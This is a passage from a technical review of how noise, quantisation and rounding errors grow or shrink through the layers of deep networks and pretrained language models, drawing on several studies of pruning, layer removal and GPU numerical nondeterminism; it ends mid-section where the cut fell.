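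The law also predicts the size of the effect fairly well. In the fixed-scale networks, η_c·G was about 1.7, so a tolerable noise of 0.38 at 8 layers means that G² was about 20. Each of the other 56 layers in a 64-layer network adds 1.10, which brings G² to about 82 and G to 9.0. The predicted tolerance at 64 layers is then 0.19, close to the measured 0.20.

The evidence for the exact factor s² is weaker. If κ were the same for plain and residual networks, a fixed scale of 1/√8 should cut the rise per layer from 18.8 to 2.35, about twice the measured value. Tarawneh accepts that κ differs between architectures, but in that case results from a single fixed scale are not enough to test how the slope depends on s. κ also falls steeply with width. When Tarawneh measured G from the scores, widening plain networks from 32 to 512 neurons cut the rise in G² from 2.05 to 0.03 per layer.

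In a separate test with 6-bit rounding, Tarawneh measured gains of 1.01 to 1.05 per layer in plain networks. These are close to the assumed value of one, though a gain of 1.05 would triple an error over 24 layers. Each doubling of depth lowered the noise that plain networks could tolerate by 38%, compared with the 32% that G predicted. Most of this gap disappeared at a width of 128.

The number of bits needed depends on how the quantiser chooses its step size. If the step is proportional to the largest value, each extra bit halves the rounding error. A common alternative, based on the average value, needs about two extra bits to halve it. With the second method, plain networks needed 1.24 more bits for every doubling of depth, and networks with 1/√D scaling needed none. Real rounding can also do more damage than Gaussian noise. Convolutional networks and vision transformers sometimes failed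 at rounding errors only about two thirds the size of the Gaussian noise they tolerated.

Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, asked what the residual connection itself contributes. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In their simplified residual networks, each residual connection skips only one layer, so adding 1 to certain weights gives a plain network that computes exactly the same function. The two types can therefore represent the same functions, and they differ only in their weights at the start and end of training.

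To compare noise sensitivity, they used the *layer cushion*,

μ = |A·x|/(|A|·|x|)

where x is the layer's input, A is its weight matrix and |A| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Noise in proportion to |A| causes an error in proportion to |A|·|x|, so a large cushion means that the error is small compared with the layer's output. In networks with 20 and 32 layers, the residual versions had larger cushions in all but two layers. Yu and Tomasi left the added 1s out of |A|, which favours the residual networks. This is a fair choice if noise affects only stored weights, because a residual connection has none.

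Their most striking figure is less convincing. The cushion was 0.20 for one block of a full residual network with batch normalisation, and 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the corresponding plain block. This version of the cushion replaces A with the block's Jacobian J and includes an extra factor for the number of inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, its inverse is the typical relative gain, which would be 5 for the residual block and 3.7 million for the plain one. With a gain of 3.7 million per block, ordinary 32-bit rounding would ruin the output within a few blocks.

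Batch normalisation is a more likely explanation. If it takes its averages from the images under test, doubling the block's input does not change the output, and J·x is zero apart from rounding error. A value near 10⁻⁷ is about what 32-bit rounding would leave. In the residual block, the residual connection passes x on unchanged, so J·x cannot vanish. The simplified networks have no normalisation, so their cushions are better evidence that residual connections reduce the effect of weight noise.

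### Trained image networks

The growth law did not hold for most of the convolutional networks and vision transformers that Tarawneh trained on CIFAR-10. For a deep plain network, the law implies that G rises by about 41% each time depth doubles. The table below gives the measured changes.

| Network | Change in G per doubling of depth | Change in tolerable noise |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, plain | −2% | +1% |
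| Convolutional, plain, layers start as the identity | +12% | −10% |
| Convolutional, residual, s = 1/√D | −2% | +6% |
| Convolutional, residual, s = 1/√8 | +1% | +4% |
| Convolutional, residual, s = 1 | +6% | −1% |
| Convolutional, residual, pre-norm | −2% | +4% |
| Convolutional, plain, normalised | −22% | +11% |
| Vision transformer, pre-norm | −4% | +5% |
| Vision transformer, pre-norm, s = 1/√D | −8% | +9% |
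| Vision transformer, post-norm | +3% | −1% |

Most of these changes are small, and G often falls. In the pre-norm vision transformer with 1/√D scaling, the tolerable noise rose from 0.40 at 2 layers to 0.55 at 32, and the bits needed fell from 3.0 to 2.3. G still predicted the tolerable noise well, so the faulty assumption was that the relative gain is one.

Tarawneh attributes the flat curves to mild attenuation acquired in training. Mild attenuation would be enough, since at a relative gain of 0.9 the total from independent errors comes close to its limit within 10 layers. But each depth in the table is a separately trained network, so the layers of deeper networks may instead each add less fresh error, and G alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

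Tarawneh used the networks with normalisation to test three predictions written down in advance. The first was that G would hardly grow in a pre-norm residual network. Because the stream outgrows the updates, noise in the branch of layer l should add only about 1/l to G². The sum of these terms rises from 2.7 for 8 layers to 4.7 for 64. The prediction held, as G did not grow at all in the trained networks.

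Tarawneh's second prediction was that G would grow in a plain convolutional network that normalises each layer's output, as in other plain networks before training. After training, G fell instead. The size of the fall is uncertain because the deepest of these networks had learned little. Their accuracy was 54% at 32 layers and 27% at 64, compared with 67% to 69% for the pre-norm networks at every depth. The third prediction, that the tolerable noise would follow G in both kinds of network, held for the pre-norm networks. The results for the others were consistent with it, but only within a wide margin of error.

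In the post-norm vision transformer, G rose by only about 12% between 2 and 32 layers, although the theory of random networks allows exponential growth.

### Pretrained language models

Tarawneh also tested four GPT-2 models and five Pythia models, all without further training. The noise affected the weights and inputs of the linear layers inside the transformer blocks, but not the first and last layers of the model. Here the tolerable noise is the level that halves the model's accuracy at predicting the next token.

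| Model | Layers | Width | G | Tolerable noise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 7.3 | 0.146 | 1.06 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 5.5 | 0.205 | 1.13 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 1,280 | 3.9 | 0.261 | 1.01 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 3.4 | 0.301 | 1.02 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 84.8 | 0.050 | 4.22 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 52.7 | 0.080 | 4.21 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 29.7 | 0.126 | 3.73 |
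| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 5.6 | 0.218 | 1.21 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 7.5 | 0.202 | 1.52 |

From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL, the amplification roughly halved and the tolerable noise doubled. These results rule out strong exponential accumulation of relative error over 48 layers, at least for random noise. They do not show that depth made the models more robust, because the deeper models are also wider.

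The relation between G and the tolerable noise assumes that the output error is proportional to the noise. Measuring G at two noise levels tests this. For the GPT-2 models, the values at 0.2% and 1% noise agreed to within about 1%. For Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, G was 1.87 and 1.56 times as large at the lower level, so the error grew less than proportionally even when the noise was tiny. Tarawneh suspects that a few extremely large activations cause this, and does not claim that the law applies to these two models. Pythia-410M passed the check but still tolerated far more noise than 1.45/G, for unknown reasons.

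GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M have the same number of layers and the same width, but their values of G differ by a factor of more than five. Depth and width alone therefore do not determine how strongly a language model amplifies noise. The largest model tested has about 1.5 billion parameters, so frontier models may not behave like GPT-2.

Tarawneh also looked for the cancellation between inherited and new errors that Chen and colleagues found in Qwen3-32B. In the small fully connected networks, the two kinds of error were almost uncorrelated on average. In the convolutional networks, the correlation was also weak, and where it was noticeable, the errors mostly reinforced each other.

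Chen and colleagues, however, count the errors differently from Tarawneh. They separated the branch's response to the inherited error from the fresh error caused by rounded weights, and found that the response accounted for 99.9% of the cancellation. Tarawneh counts this response as part of the inherited error. Fresh errors were therefore nearly independent of inherited ones in both studies, and the cancellation in Qwen3-32B is mostly a lower gain.

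### Noise in analogue hardware

Neural networks built from lasers or analogue circuits have such noise in every neuron. The best-known result on how it accumulates comes from *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, by Semenova, Larger and Brunner. They began with untrained networks in which each neuron takes the average of all 200 neurons in the previous layer. This averaging leaves mainly the error that all the neurons share. Each layer multiplies that error by the slope of its activation function, so the slope is the layer's gain.

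Noise does not accumulate through the layers if the slope of the activation function is below one everywhere. In simulations with 12 layers, the noise stayed near the level of a single neuron when the steepest slope was 1. When the steepest slope was 1.5, the noise grew quickly at first and then levelled off. It levelled off because the activation function was a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, and large errors reach the flat parts. With steeper functions, the noise reached a higher limit in fewer layers.

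In trained networks, the weights matter as well. For noise that is independent between neurons, each layer multiplies the variance by

(number of inputs) × (mean squared weight) × (mean squared slope)

This is the squared gain χ of random networks, but computed with the trained weights. Noise can still grow when the slope is below one if the weights are large. The formula accurately predicted the noise in three trained networks, but each had only two hidden layers, so the evidence on the effect of depth comes from the untrained networks.

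In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) injected noise into one layer at a time in networks trained on handwritten digits. When the networks had up to three hidden layers of 20 neurons, noise in an early layer lowered accuracy more than the same noise in a later one. They attribute this to the first two factors of the formula, whose product was above one for every weight matrix.

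That explanation omits the slope of the sigmoid. The slope never exceeds ¼ in these networks, so the sigmoid multiplies the variance of small errors by at most 1/16. In the network with three hidden layers, the products between hidden layers were 13.3 and 17.0. With the slope included, the variance is therefore multiplied by at most 0.83 and 1.06, which correspond to gains of at most 0.91 and 1.03, so small independent errors hardly grow between the hidden layers. Early noise may instead do more damage because strong noise drives neurons towards 0 or 1 whatever their input, and the later layers then lose part of the signal as well.

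The sigmoid's small slope, which shrinks a small disturbance at least fourfold, does explain why noise added to a neuron before the activation function did much less harm than noise added afterwards. Wider networks were also more robust, as were networks that had three copies of each neuron and averaged the copies' outputs in the next layer.

In *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025), Kolesnikov and Semenova compared two convolutional networks that both recognised about 92% of handwritten digits. The same noise in the convolutional layer caused output variances that differed by orders of magnitude because the networks had different weights in the final layer. Independent noise contributes to the output variance in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, while shared noise contributes in proportion to the square of their sum.

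The networks had 3,380 neurons before the output. If all the weights leading to one output were 0.01, shared noise would add 3,380 times as much variance to that output as independent noise would. If half of them were −0.01 instead, the shared noise would cancel completely. Measuring a network's accuracy without noise does not show which case applies.

Tests of analogue noise on language models still use small models. The survey of earlier work in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) lists only models with one to three billion parameters.

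### Training with noise

A network can learn to tolerate noise when trained with it. *Noisy Machines* (2020) combined noise in the weights with distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another's outputs, and reached up to twice the noise tolerance of earlier methods. In *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. Moderate independent noise during training made the network more robust and hardly changed its accuracy without noise. Training with additive noise shared by the whole layer made it almost immune to that noise, even at levels higher than those used in training. The network could gain this immunity by learning outgoing weights that sum to nearly zero.

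These networks are shallow, and Tarawneh found that the benefit of training with noise shrinks with depth. It raised the amount of noise shallow networks could tolerate by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2. In plain fully connected networks, the factor fell to 1.3 at 16 layers and to about 1.0 at 24. In networks with 1/√D scaling, it fell only from 2.2 at 8 layers to 1.9 at 64. In pre-norm vision transformers, it fell from 2.0 at 2 layers to 1.67 at 16, which cancelled the extra tolerance that deeper versions otherwise had.

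Part of the decline comes from too little training. In residual convolutional networks with a branch scale of 1, the factor fell from 2.0 at 8 layers to 1.0 at 64 layers. Training for twice as long raised the 64-layer factor to 1.44 and barely changed the 8-layer factor.

To find the rest of the cause, Tarawneh injected small noise into one layer at a time in plain fully connected networks. Training with noise had made every layer less sensitive and reduced G² to between 30% and 40% of its usual value at every depth from 4 to 24 layers. This alone would raise the tolerable noise by a factor of about 1.7 regardless of depth. But the product η_c·G, which should stay constant, fell with depth relative to its value in ordinary networks, reaching 0.59 times that value at 24 layers. This cancelled the gain (1.7 × 0.59 ≈ 1.0). The deep networks trained with noise still handled small errors better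 than ordinary ones, but they lost this advantage at large errors, where the output error is no longer proportional to the noise and G no longer describes it.

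## Error growth measured in pretrained language models

Adding noise throughout a network shows only how large the final error becomes. To find where error grows, Basu and colleagues took six pretrained language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters, disturbed each one once, near the input, and compared the disturbed and undisturbed hidden states after every layer. Unless stated otherwise, gains in this section are relative gains for the error actually present.

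### The ratio ρ

The disturbance entered at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Basu and colleagues then tracked the squared relative error V and its ratio from one layer to the next:

V(l) = |e(l)|²/|h(l)|²

ρ(l) = V(l+1)/V(l)

Since V is a squared quantity, the relative gain is √ρ, and a layer with ρ = 0.25 halves the relative error. The ratio also includes any new error the layer adds, so in a compressed model, a ρ of 1.2 could mean that the layer amplifies the error in its input or that it adds error of its own. Here both runs use the same weights, so the only new error comes from rounding.

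| Model | Layers | Transitions with ρ below 1 | Largest ρ | Largest relative gain | Ceiling on total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 11 of 11 | 0.96 | 0.98 | below 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 21 of 23 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 13 of 23 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 30 | 19 of 29 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 17 of 31 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 18 of 35 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 11 |

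The last column gives a ceiling on the total error growth, calculated from the other columns by assuming that every amplifying transition had the largest ρ and that the rest did not shrink the error. Even in this worst case, the relative error in Mistral-7B grew by a factor of at most 2.5 over 31 transitions, almost half of which amplify it. The ceilings are uncertain because the largest ρ varied between 1.1 and 1.7 from run to run. With a ρ of 1.7, the ceiling for Qwen3-8B would be 91.

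GPT-2 Small, where every transition shrinks the error, is not typical. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, Basu and colleagues measured a ρ of 9.41, so the relative error tripled. Jaca and colleagues found that the absolute error in their 1.5-billion-parameter model grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level in the middle and shrank towards the end. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) used typing errors in maths problems as the disturbance and found two patterns across five models. In some, the hidden state changed direction sharply at first, and the middle layers then absorbed the change. In others, the change accumulated towards the output, and this pattern was stronger in the larger models of a family.

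### Why relative error can fall while absolute error grows

Let α be the factor by which a layer enlarges the hidden state and β its absolute gain. Then

ρ = β²/α²

In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, α² is 123 and ρ is about 0.25, so β² is about 31. The error grows about 5.5 times, but the relative error halves. In the model's last layers, ρ is about 0.65, which reduces the relative error by a fifth per layer. According to Basu and colleagues, the relative error increases in the final layer of GPT-2 Medium, where the attention part produces an unusually large output and the error grows faster than the hidden state.

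Normalisation does little to damp a random error. LayerNorm removes the part of a small error that shifts all entries equally and the part that points along the hidden state. In GPT-2 Small, these are 2 of 768 directions, so a random error loses about 0.3% of its squared size. An error that lies mainly in one of these directions loses more. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared disturbances of equal size and found that those that changed only the length of the hidden state grew 7.8-fold by the final layer, while those that changed its direction grew 24.8-fold.

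Basu and colleagues also reject damping by normalisation because each branch can greatly enlarge some errors. They measured the operator norm of each branch's Jacobian, including the division by the size of the stream, and obtained values of about 300 to 13,000. These are worst-case gains, and an ordinary error grows far less, as the factor of 5.5 in the first layer shows. They also proved that contraction is guaranteed if the hidden state grows by a factor of more than one plus this norm. No hidden state in their measurements grows 300-fold in a single layer, so the theorem does not explain the contraction they observed.

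Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, reports much smaller norms for the branches of GPT-2 Medium. The norm is 17.7 in the first layer and 1.8 in the second, falls to 0.75 in the 21st, and rises to 2.2 in the last. Garcia estimated these norms by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the Jacobian to a vector and measures how much the vector grows. Finding the operator norm also requires applying the transposed Jacobian, which Garcia's finite differences do not provide. The figures are therefore safest read as lower bounds, and they need not contradict those of Basu and colleagues.

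The same method gave a different profile for Pythia-410M, which has the same depth and width as GPT-2 Medium. Its norms rise from 1.05 in the 13th layer to 12.3 in the last. This may partly explain why Tarawneh found that Pythia-410M amplifies noise about five times as strongly as GPT-2 Medium.

Normalisation removes little of the error directly, but it weakens a branch's response to errors as the stream grows, as in random pre-norm networks. Basu and colleagues' explanation therefore depends on normalisation too.

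### How fast the residual stream grows

In a pre-norm network with random weights, the norm of the residual stream grows as the square root of depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reports faster growth in trained models. In GPT2-XL, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly fivefold in total. An error of constant absolute size would shrink by about four fifths relative to the stream over these layers. Budzinskiy and colleagues measured exponential growth in the absolute rounding error of the same model, but the relative error may not have grown.

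The growth is surprising because normalisation gives every branch an input of roughly the same size. Heimersheim and Turner traced much of the growth to the weights. The matrices that produce the attention output grow with depth at about the same rate as the output. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random normalised vectors to the feed-forward parts, the outputs also grew exponentially from layer 30 to layer 43.

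Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation is that the stream grows because layers outweigh old information instead of deleting it. To delete it, a branch would have to add its exact negative. But the branch receives only the normalised stream, so it cannot easily match the size of what it should cancel. If each layer instead writes its new information a few per cent larger than the layer before, the new information gradually outweighs the old. Not every model fits this explanation. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream shrinks over part of the depth, so deletion must be possible to some extent.

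The stream's growth also depends on the direction of the updates. To enlarge the stream by 4.5%, an update perpendicular to it has to be 30% as large as the stream, while an update pointing along it needs to be only 4.5% as large. The updates observed in GPT2-XL would have been far too small to produce the observed growth if they were perpendicular, so they must partly point along the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* describes such alignment as natural, because each layer computes its update from the stream itself. In its tests, the streams of standard models became up to 120 times as large as those of models designed to avoid this growth.

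*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that the large outputs come from the learned factors by which a normalisation layer multiplies each entry after rescaling, since training penalises large values in the other weights. *LayerRoPE* examined these factors in 16 language models and found that about 99% of their dimensions follow a shared path from layer to layer. It proposes that the growing norms encode each layer's position in the network, which would make the growth useful.

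Growth rates differ among newer models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the residual stream grows by 11% per layer in GPT-2 Small, 8% in Gemma-2-2B and 33% in Qwen3-8B-Base. But the Qwen model's stream grew only 4.4-fold over the layers analysed, which would take just over five layers at 33% per layer. The growth is therefore either uneven or limited to a short stretch. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) supports the first possibility. In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the hidden state stayed roughly the same size for the first three quarters of the layers and then grew sharply. In such a model, dilution by the growing stream should reduce the relative error mainly near the end.

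Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that layer updates in Llama 3.1 70B become much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the network. Many updates before that point partly cancel what is already in the stream, while later ones mostly reinforce it.

A single token can also distort these measurements. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, in every model it tested, the hidden state of one token suddenly becomes very large at a particular layer, such as layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B. Suppose 512 tokens have hidden states of size 1 and errors of size 0.01, and one hidden state then grows to 100 while all the errors stay the same. If one pools the tokens before dividing, the relative error falls from 0.01 to 0.0022, and ρ is 0.05. This would look like very strong contraction, although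 nothing changed for 511 of the 512 tokens.

### Errors that enter at later layers

An error injected at the embeddings reaches layer 20 only after 19 layers have reshaped it. Errors that compression introduces in layer 20 may point in different directions, so ρ may not apply to them. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, therefore added random noise after one chosen layer at a time. They measured the relative error without squaring it, then divided its value after the last layer by its value where the noise was added to get the *drift ratio*.

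In LLaMA-2-7B, a relative error of 1% grew through the subsequent layers if it entered early. If it entered in the middle or late layers, the subsequent layers usually absorbed it and turned the hidden state back towards its original direction. Depth alone did not predict the result, since layers a few positions apart could have different drift ratios. When the error was 0.01%, the relative error grew from every injection point tested. Jing and colleagues conclude that layers amplify small errors and absorb large ones, because large errors engage the nonlinear parts of the network.

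Rounding could produce the same pattern. Jing and colleagues ran their experiments in FP16, where a single rounding can cause a relative error of up to about 0.05%, five times the smaller disturbance. Suppose the later layers halve every inherited error and rounding adds an independent 0.05% in total. A 1% error would then fall to about 0.5%, while a 0.01% error would rise to about 0.05%. Jing and colleagues argue that the smooth transition between the two cases rules out numerical artefacts, but rounding would also give a smooth transition.

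Two other results count against their explanation. Basu and colleagues found the same contraction for disturbances between 0.1% and 10% in GPT-2 Small, and in Jaca and colleagues' model the error stayed proportional to the disturbance until rounding error dominated. Repeating the LLaMA-2-7B test in 32-bit arithmetic would show whether small errors really behave differently in that model.

The way the noise was scaled adds another uncertainty. Jing and colleagues pooled the hidden states of all tokens and spread the noise evenly over them. If one token's hidden state is extremely large, an error of 1% relative to the pooled states can be a much larger percentage of an ordinary token's hidden state.

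### Does ρ predict the damage from pruning?

Compression does the most harm in the early layers of GPT-2 Small, and the gains of the later layers do not explain why. Basu and colleagues calculated how strongly the later layers should shrink an error from each layer. This predicted shrinkage had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the damage from compressing that layer, so compression tended to do more damage where the errors should have shrunk more. They treat the correlation as support for their approach, though they note that the extreme sensitivity of the earliest layers inflates it.

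They also suggest that errors made inside the first layer are harmful because they bypass its strong contraction. But that contraction only halves the relative error, which is far too little to explain why compressing one matrix in that layer raised perplexity 20,000-fold.

Comparisons between models also give little support for ρ as a predictor of pruning damage. When Basu and colleagues removed half the weights, the perplexity of GPT-2 Small rose 120-fold, although all its layers shrink errors. LFM2-2.6B and Mistral-7B have many layers that amplify errors, but their perplexity rose only 7-fold and 11-fold. Qwen3-8B, whose largest ρ is 1.33, did collapse, and its perplexity rose 42,922-fold. Basu and colleagues think that wider models tolerate more pruning because they have more redundancy. Their formula combining ρ with width ranked the six models almost correctly by damage, but they had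 fitted it to those same models.

The damage from pruning depends greatly on which weights are removed. The figures above come from a simplified pruning rule that does not use the hidden states of real text. Removing half the weights of GPT-2 Small with Wanda, a rule that does use them, raised its perplexity only from 15.7 to 34.6. Both tests started from the same model with the same gains, so most of the difference must come from the fresh error.

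Jing and colleagues had more success using the drift ratio to correct existing methods for deciding how much to prune from each layer. Their correction moves some of the pruning from layers whose errors grow to layers whose errors the rest of the network absorbs. With 70% of the weights removed from LLaMA-2-7B, it lowered perplexity from 30.6 to 23.2 with one method and from 31.8 to 30.0 with another. Random corrections made both results worse, so the drift ratio contains useful information. But the drift-ratio correction slightly worsened both methods on LLaMA-2-13B. A simpler method called ATP, which prunes each layer a little more than the one before, reached a perplexity of 22.0 on LLaMA-2-7B without measuring drift ratios.

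### Removing whole layers

A layer that does nothing has a ρ of exactly 1, so Basu and colleagues tried removing the layers with ρ closest to 1. A layer that rotates every hidden state also has a ρ of 1 and may be essential, so ρ alone can't show that a layer is safe to remove. The criterion still worked as a rough guide for LLaMA-2-7B, where the distance of ρ from 1 had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the damage from removing a layer. The layer with ρ closest to 1, at 1.043, was the least harmful to remove and raised perplexity by only 0.22.

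They compared this criterion with Block Influence, which removes the layers that change the direction of the hidden state least, and with an equal blend of the two. The table gives the perplexity after removal.

| Model | Original | Layers removed | ρ closest to 1 | Block Influence | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.5 | 4 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.5 | 8 | 16.2 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
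| Mistral-7B | 6.3 | 4 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13.5 | 4 | 33.4 | 46.2 | not reported |

Perplexity alone is not enough to decide which criterion is better. Removing four layers chosen using Block Influence left LLaMA-2-7B with 68.2% accuracy on four question-answering and reasoning tests, compared with 65.1% when the layers were chosen using ρ. In Mistral-7B, ρ did not correlate significantly with the damage from removing a layer (0.12), but the relative size of the layer's update did (0.48).

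The reported speeds are less reliable. Basu and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B ran 1.22 times as fast after they deleted four of its 32 layers. Since all its layers require about the same computation, the speedup should be at most 32/28, or 1.14. Mistral-7B became slower when they deleted four layers selected using Block Influence, and they attribute the slowdown to disrupted caching. But deleting any four layers leaves the same amount of computation, so differences in timing between the selection criteria probably come from the measurement or the software.

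In Garcia's experiments, deleting one randomly chosen layer from GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by about 5% on average, and choosing the layer carefully did no better. But deleting the layer that Garcia's test rated hardest to replace raised perplexity from 19 to nearly 10,000. Removing five layers raised perplexity by 52% with careful selection and by 99% with random selection.

A layer can matter to a model's predictions even if it has little effect on later layers. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the updates of later layers changed little. But skipping them changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping earlier layers did, because their updates go directly into the stream from which the model computes its output.

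### What a few inputs cannot guarantee

Basu and colleagues compared the six models on 512 tokens each. They describe ρ as a measure of typical behaviour that does not guarantee stability. A layer's gain can vary considerably between inputs. In Garcia's measurements of Pythia-410M, the norm of one branch ranged from 3.4 to 9.5 over only ten prompts.

An error's growth depends even more on its direction. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed full Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. In the early layers of the Llama model, an error in the most stretched direction grew about a million times as much as one in the least stretched direction. In the middle layers, the ratio was still between 100 and 1,000. A single ρ averages the growth over these directions, weighted by how much of the error lies in each.

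Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers gives the Jacobian of the whole stack. Its *effective rank* is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the stretching. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096. By the definition of effective rank, the worst-case gain of the whole stack must be at least √(4,096/6.7), or about 25, times its typical gain. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to 42 after, so the concentration of stretching in a few directions is mostly a result of training.

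A low effective rank does not imply that the other directions disappear, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe them as not surviving. If a network stretched seven directions by 1,000 and passed the other 4,089 on unchanged, its effective rank would be about 7. Their calculation also passes each token through a layer separately, so it leaves out errors that attention carries from one token to another.

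## Rounding errors in running language models

Rounding errors can make a language model answer the same question differently on two computers, even with identical weights and no added noise. This can happen under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

Computers round after every addition, so the result of a sum depends on the order of its terms. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the software and the number of requests the GPU is handling at once.

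Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, traced where the rounding happens. The GPU programs that multiply matrices or normalise hidden states mostly calculate in 32 bits and round to 16 bits only when they store their results. This last rounding causes nearly all of the error, except in attention, where the arithmetic also contributes. Two GPUs round the same number in the same way, so their stored results differ only if their 32-bit sums already differ slightly. If those sums fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the stored numbers differ by a full step in the 16-bit format BF16, which is 65,536 times the spacing of 32-bit numbers.

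Rounding therefore removes most tiny errors and greatly enlarges a few, so the gain depends on the size of the error. The gains in this section are for the error actually present, and they are absolute unless stated otherwise.

### How tiny errors vanish or grow

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied this effect in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in the 32-bit format FP32. They added a disturbance of size ε to the input embeddings in a chosen direction v and compared the final hidden states f:

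D = |f(x + εv) − f(x)| / ε

D is the gain of the whole network for that disturbance. The directions included the singular directions of the network's Jacobian, from the most stretched to the least. In exact arithmetic, D would approach a fixed value for each direction as ε shrinks. For the prompt "The capital of France is", that value is 615 for the most stretched direction and almost zero for the least.

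The measured gain behaved differently in three ranges of ε. Below a threshold, the disturbance did not change a single bit of the final hidden state. Islam and colleagues call this the stable regime. They searched for the threshold along all 4,096 singular directions and found an average of 9 × 10⁻¹¹, with little difference between the most and the least stretched directions. Disturbances this small are lost to rounding in FP32. A disturbance of 10⁻¹⁰ spread evenly over 4,096 numbers changes each by 1.6 × 10⁻¹², which survives rounding only in numbers below about 0.00003, so most of the disturbance is gone before the first layer.

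The chaotic regime lies just above the threshold. If even a few numbers change, some results in the first layers round differently. Each of these results shifts by a full rounding step, which changes further roundings. Islam and colleagues call this an "avalanche effect" in the early layers, where the error either disappears completely or grows rapidly. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the original direction of the disturbance hardly mattered, since disturbances in singular, coordinate and random directions all grew along similar curves.

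In the signal-dominated regime, disturbances are large (for example, ε = 0.1) and rounding errors are comparatively small. The disturbances then grow according to the singular values, as ordinary theory predicts.

When Islam and colleagues increased the disturbance in tiny steps in the chaotic regime, most steps changed nothing, so the median gain was zero. But the mean gain for the Llama model was 3.8 million on one set of prompts and 8.8 million on another. The means are large because the steps are so small. The final hidden state never moved more than 0.0001 from its starting point on the first set, or 0.015 on the second.

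### A rounding floor

A simple model reproduces the change in gain. Suppose the network has a fixed gain g for a given direction, and any disturbance above the threshold also changes the roundings, which adds an independent error of size R to the final hidden state. The measured gain is then

√(g² + (R/ε)²)

With g = 615 and R = 0.0001, the values are as follows.

| Size of disturbance, ε | Final error | Measured gain |
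|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.06 | 615 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0006 | 623 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |
| Below the threshold | 0 | 0 |

The gain rises as the disturbance shrinks because the final error stops falling. R acts as a floor.

One experiment supports this reading. Islam and colleagues averaged the final hidden state over many runs, adding noise of about 10⁻⁹ to the input each time, so that the rounding errors partly cancelled. A single run gave a gain above 900 in the most stretched direction, but with 100 runs the estimate settled near 600, close to the theoretical 615. The excess came from rounding, and the network's own gain was the same as for larger errors.

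The word "chaos" is therefore slightly misleading. In a chaotic system, an error keeps growing at the same exponential rate however small it starts. Here, a tiny error jumps to the floor and then grows no faster than any other error of that size. The regimes also appeared in BF16, a coarser format, at larger disturbances, and in 64-bit arithmetic, a finer one, at smaller disturbances. Blumenfeld and colleagues had found the same pattern in theory for networks with quantised activations, where the gain also increases as the error shrinks.

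Above the floor, a constant gain predicts the final error fairly well. FP16 rounds eight times as finely as BF16, so with a constant gain the final error should be eight times smaller with FP16. In the five models that Zhu and colleagues tested, it was between 4.8 and 7.4 times smaller.

### How rounding errors build up

Zhu and colleagues followed rounding errors through Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They generated a text in FP32, made the BF16 model process exactly the same tokens, and compared the two after every layer. They divided each error into three parts:

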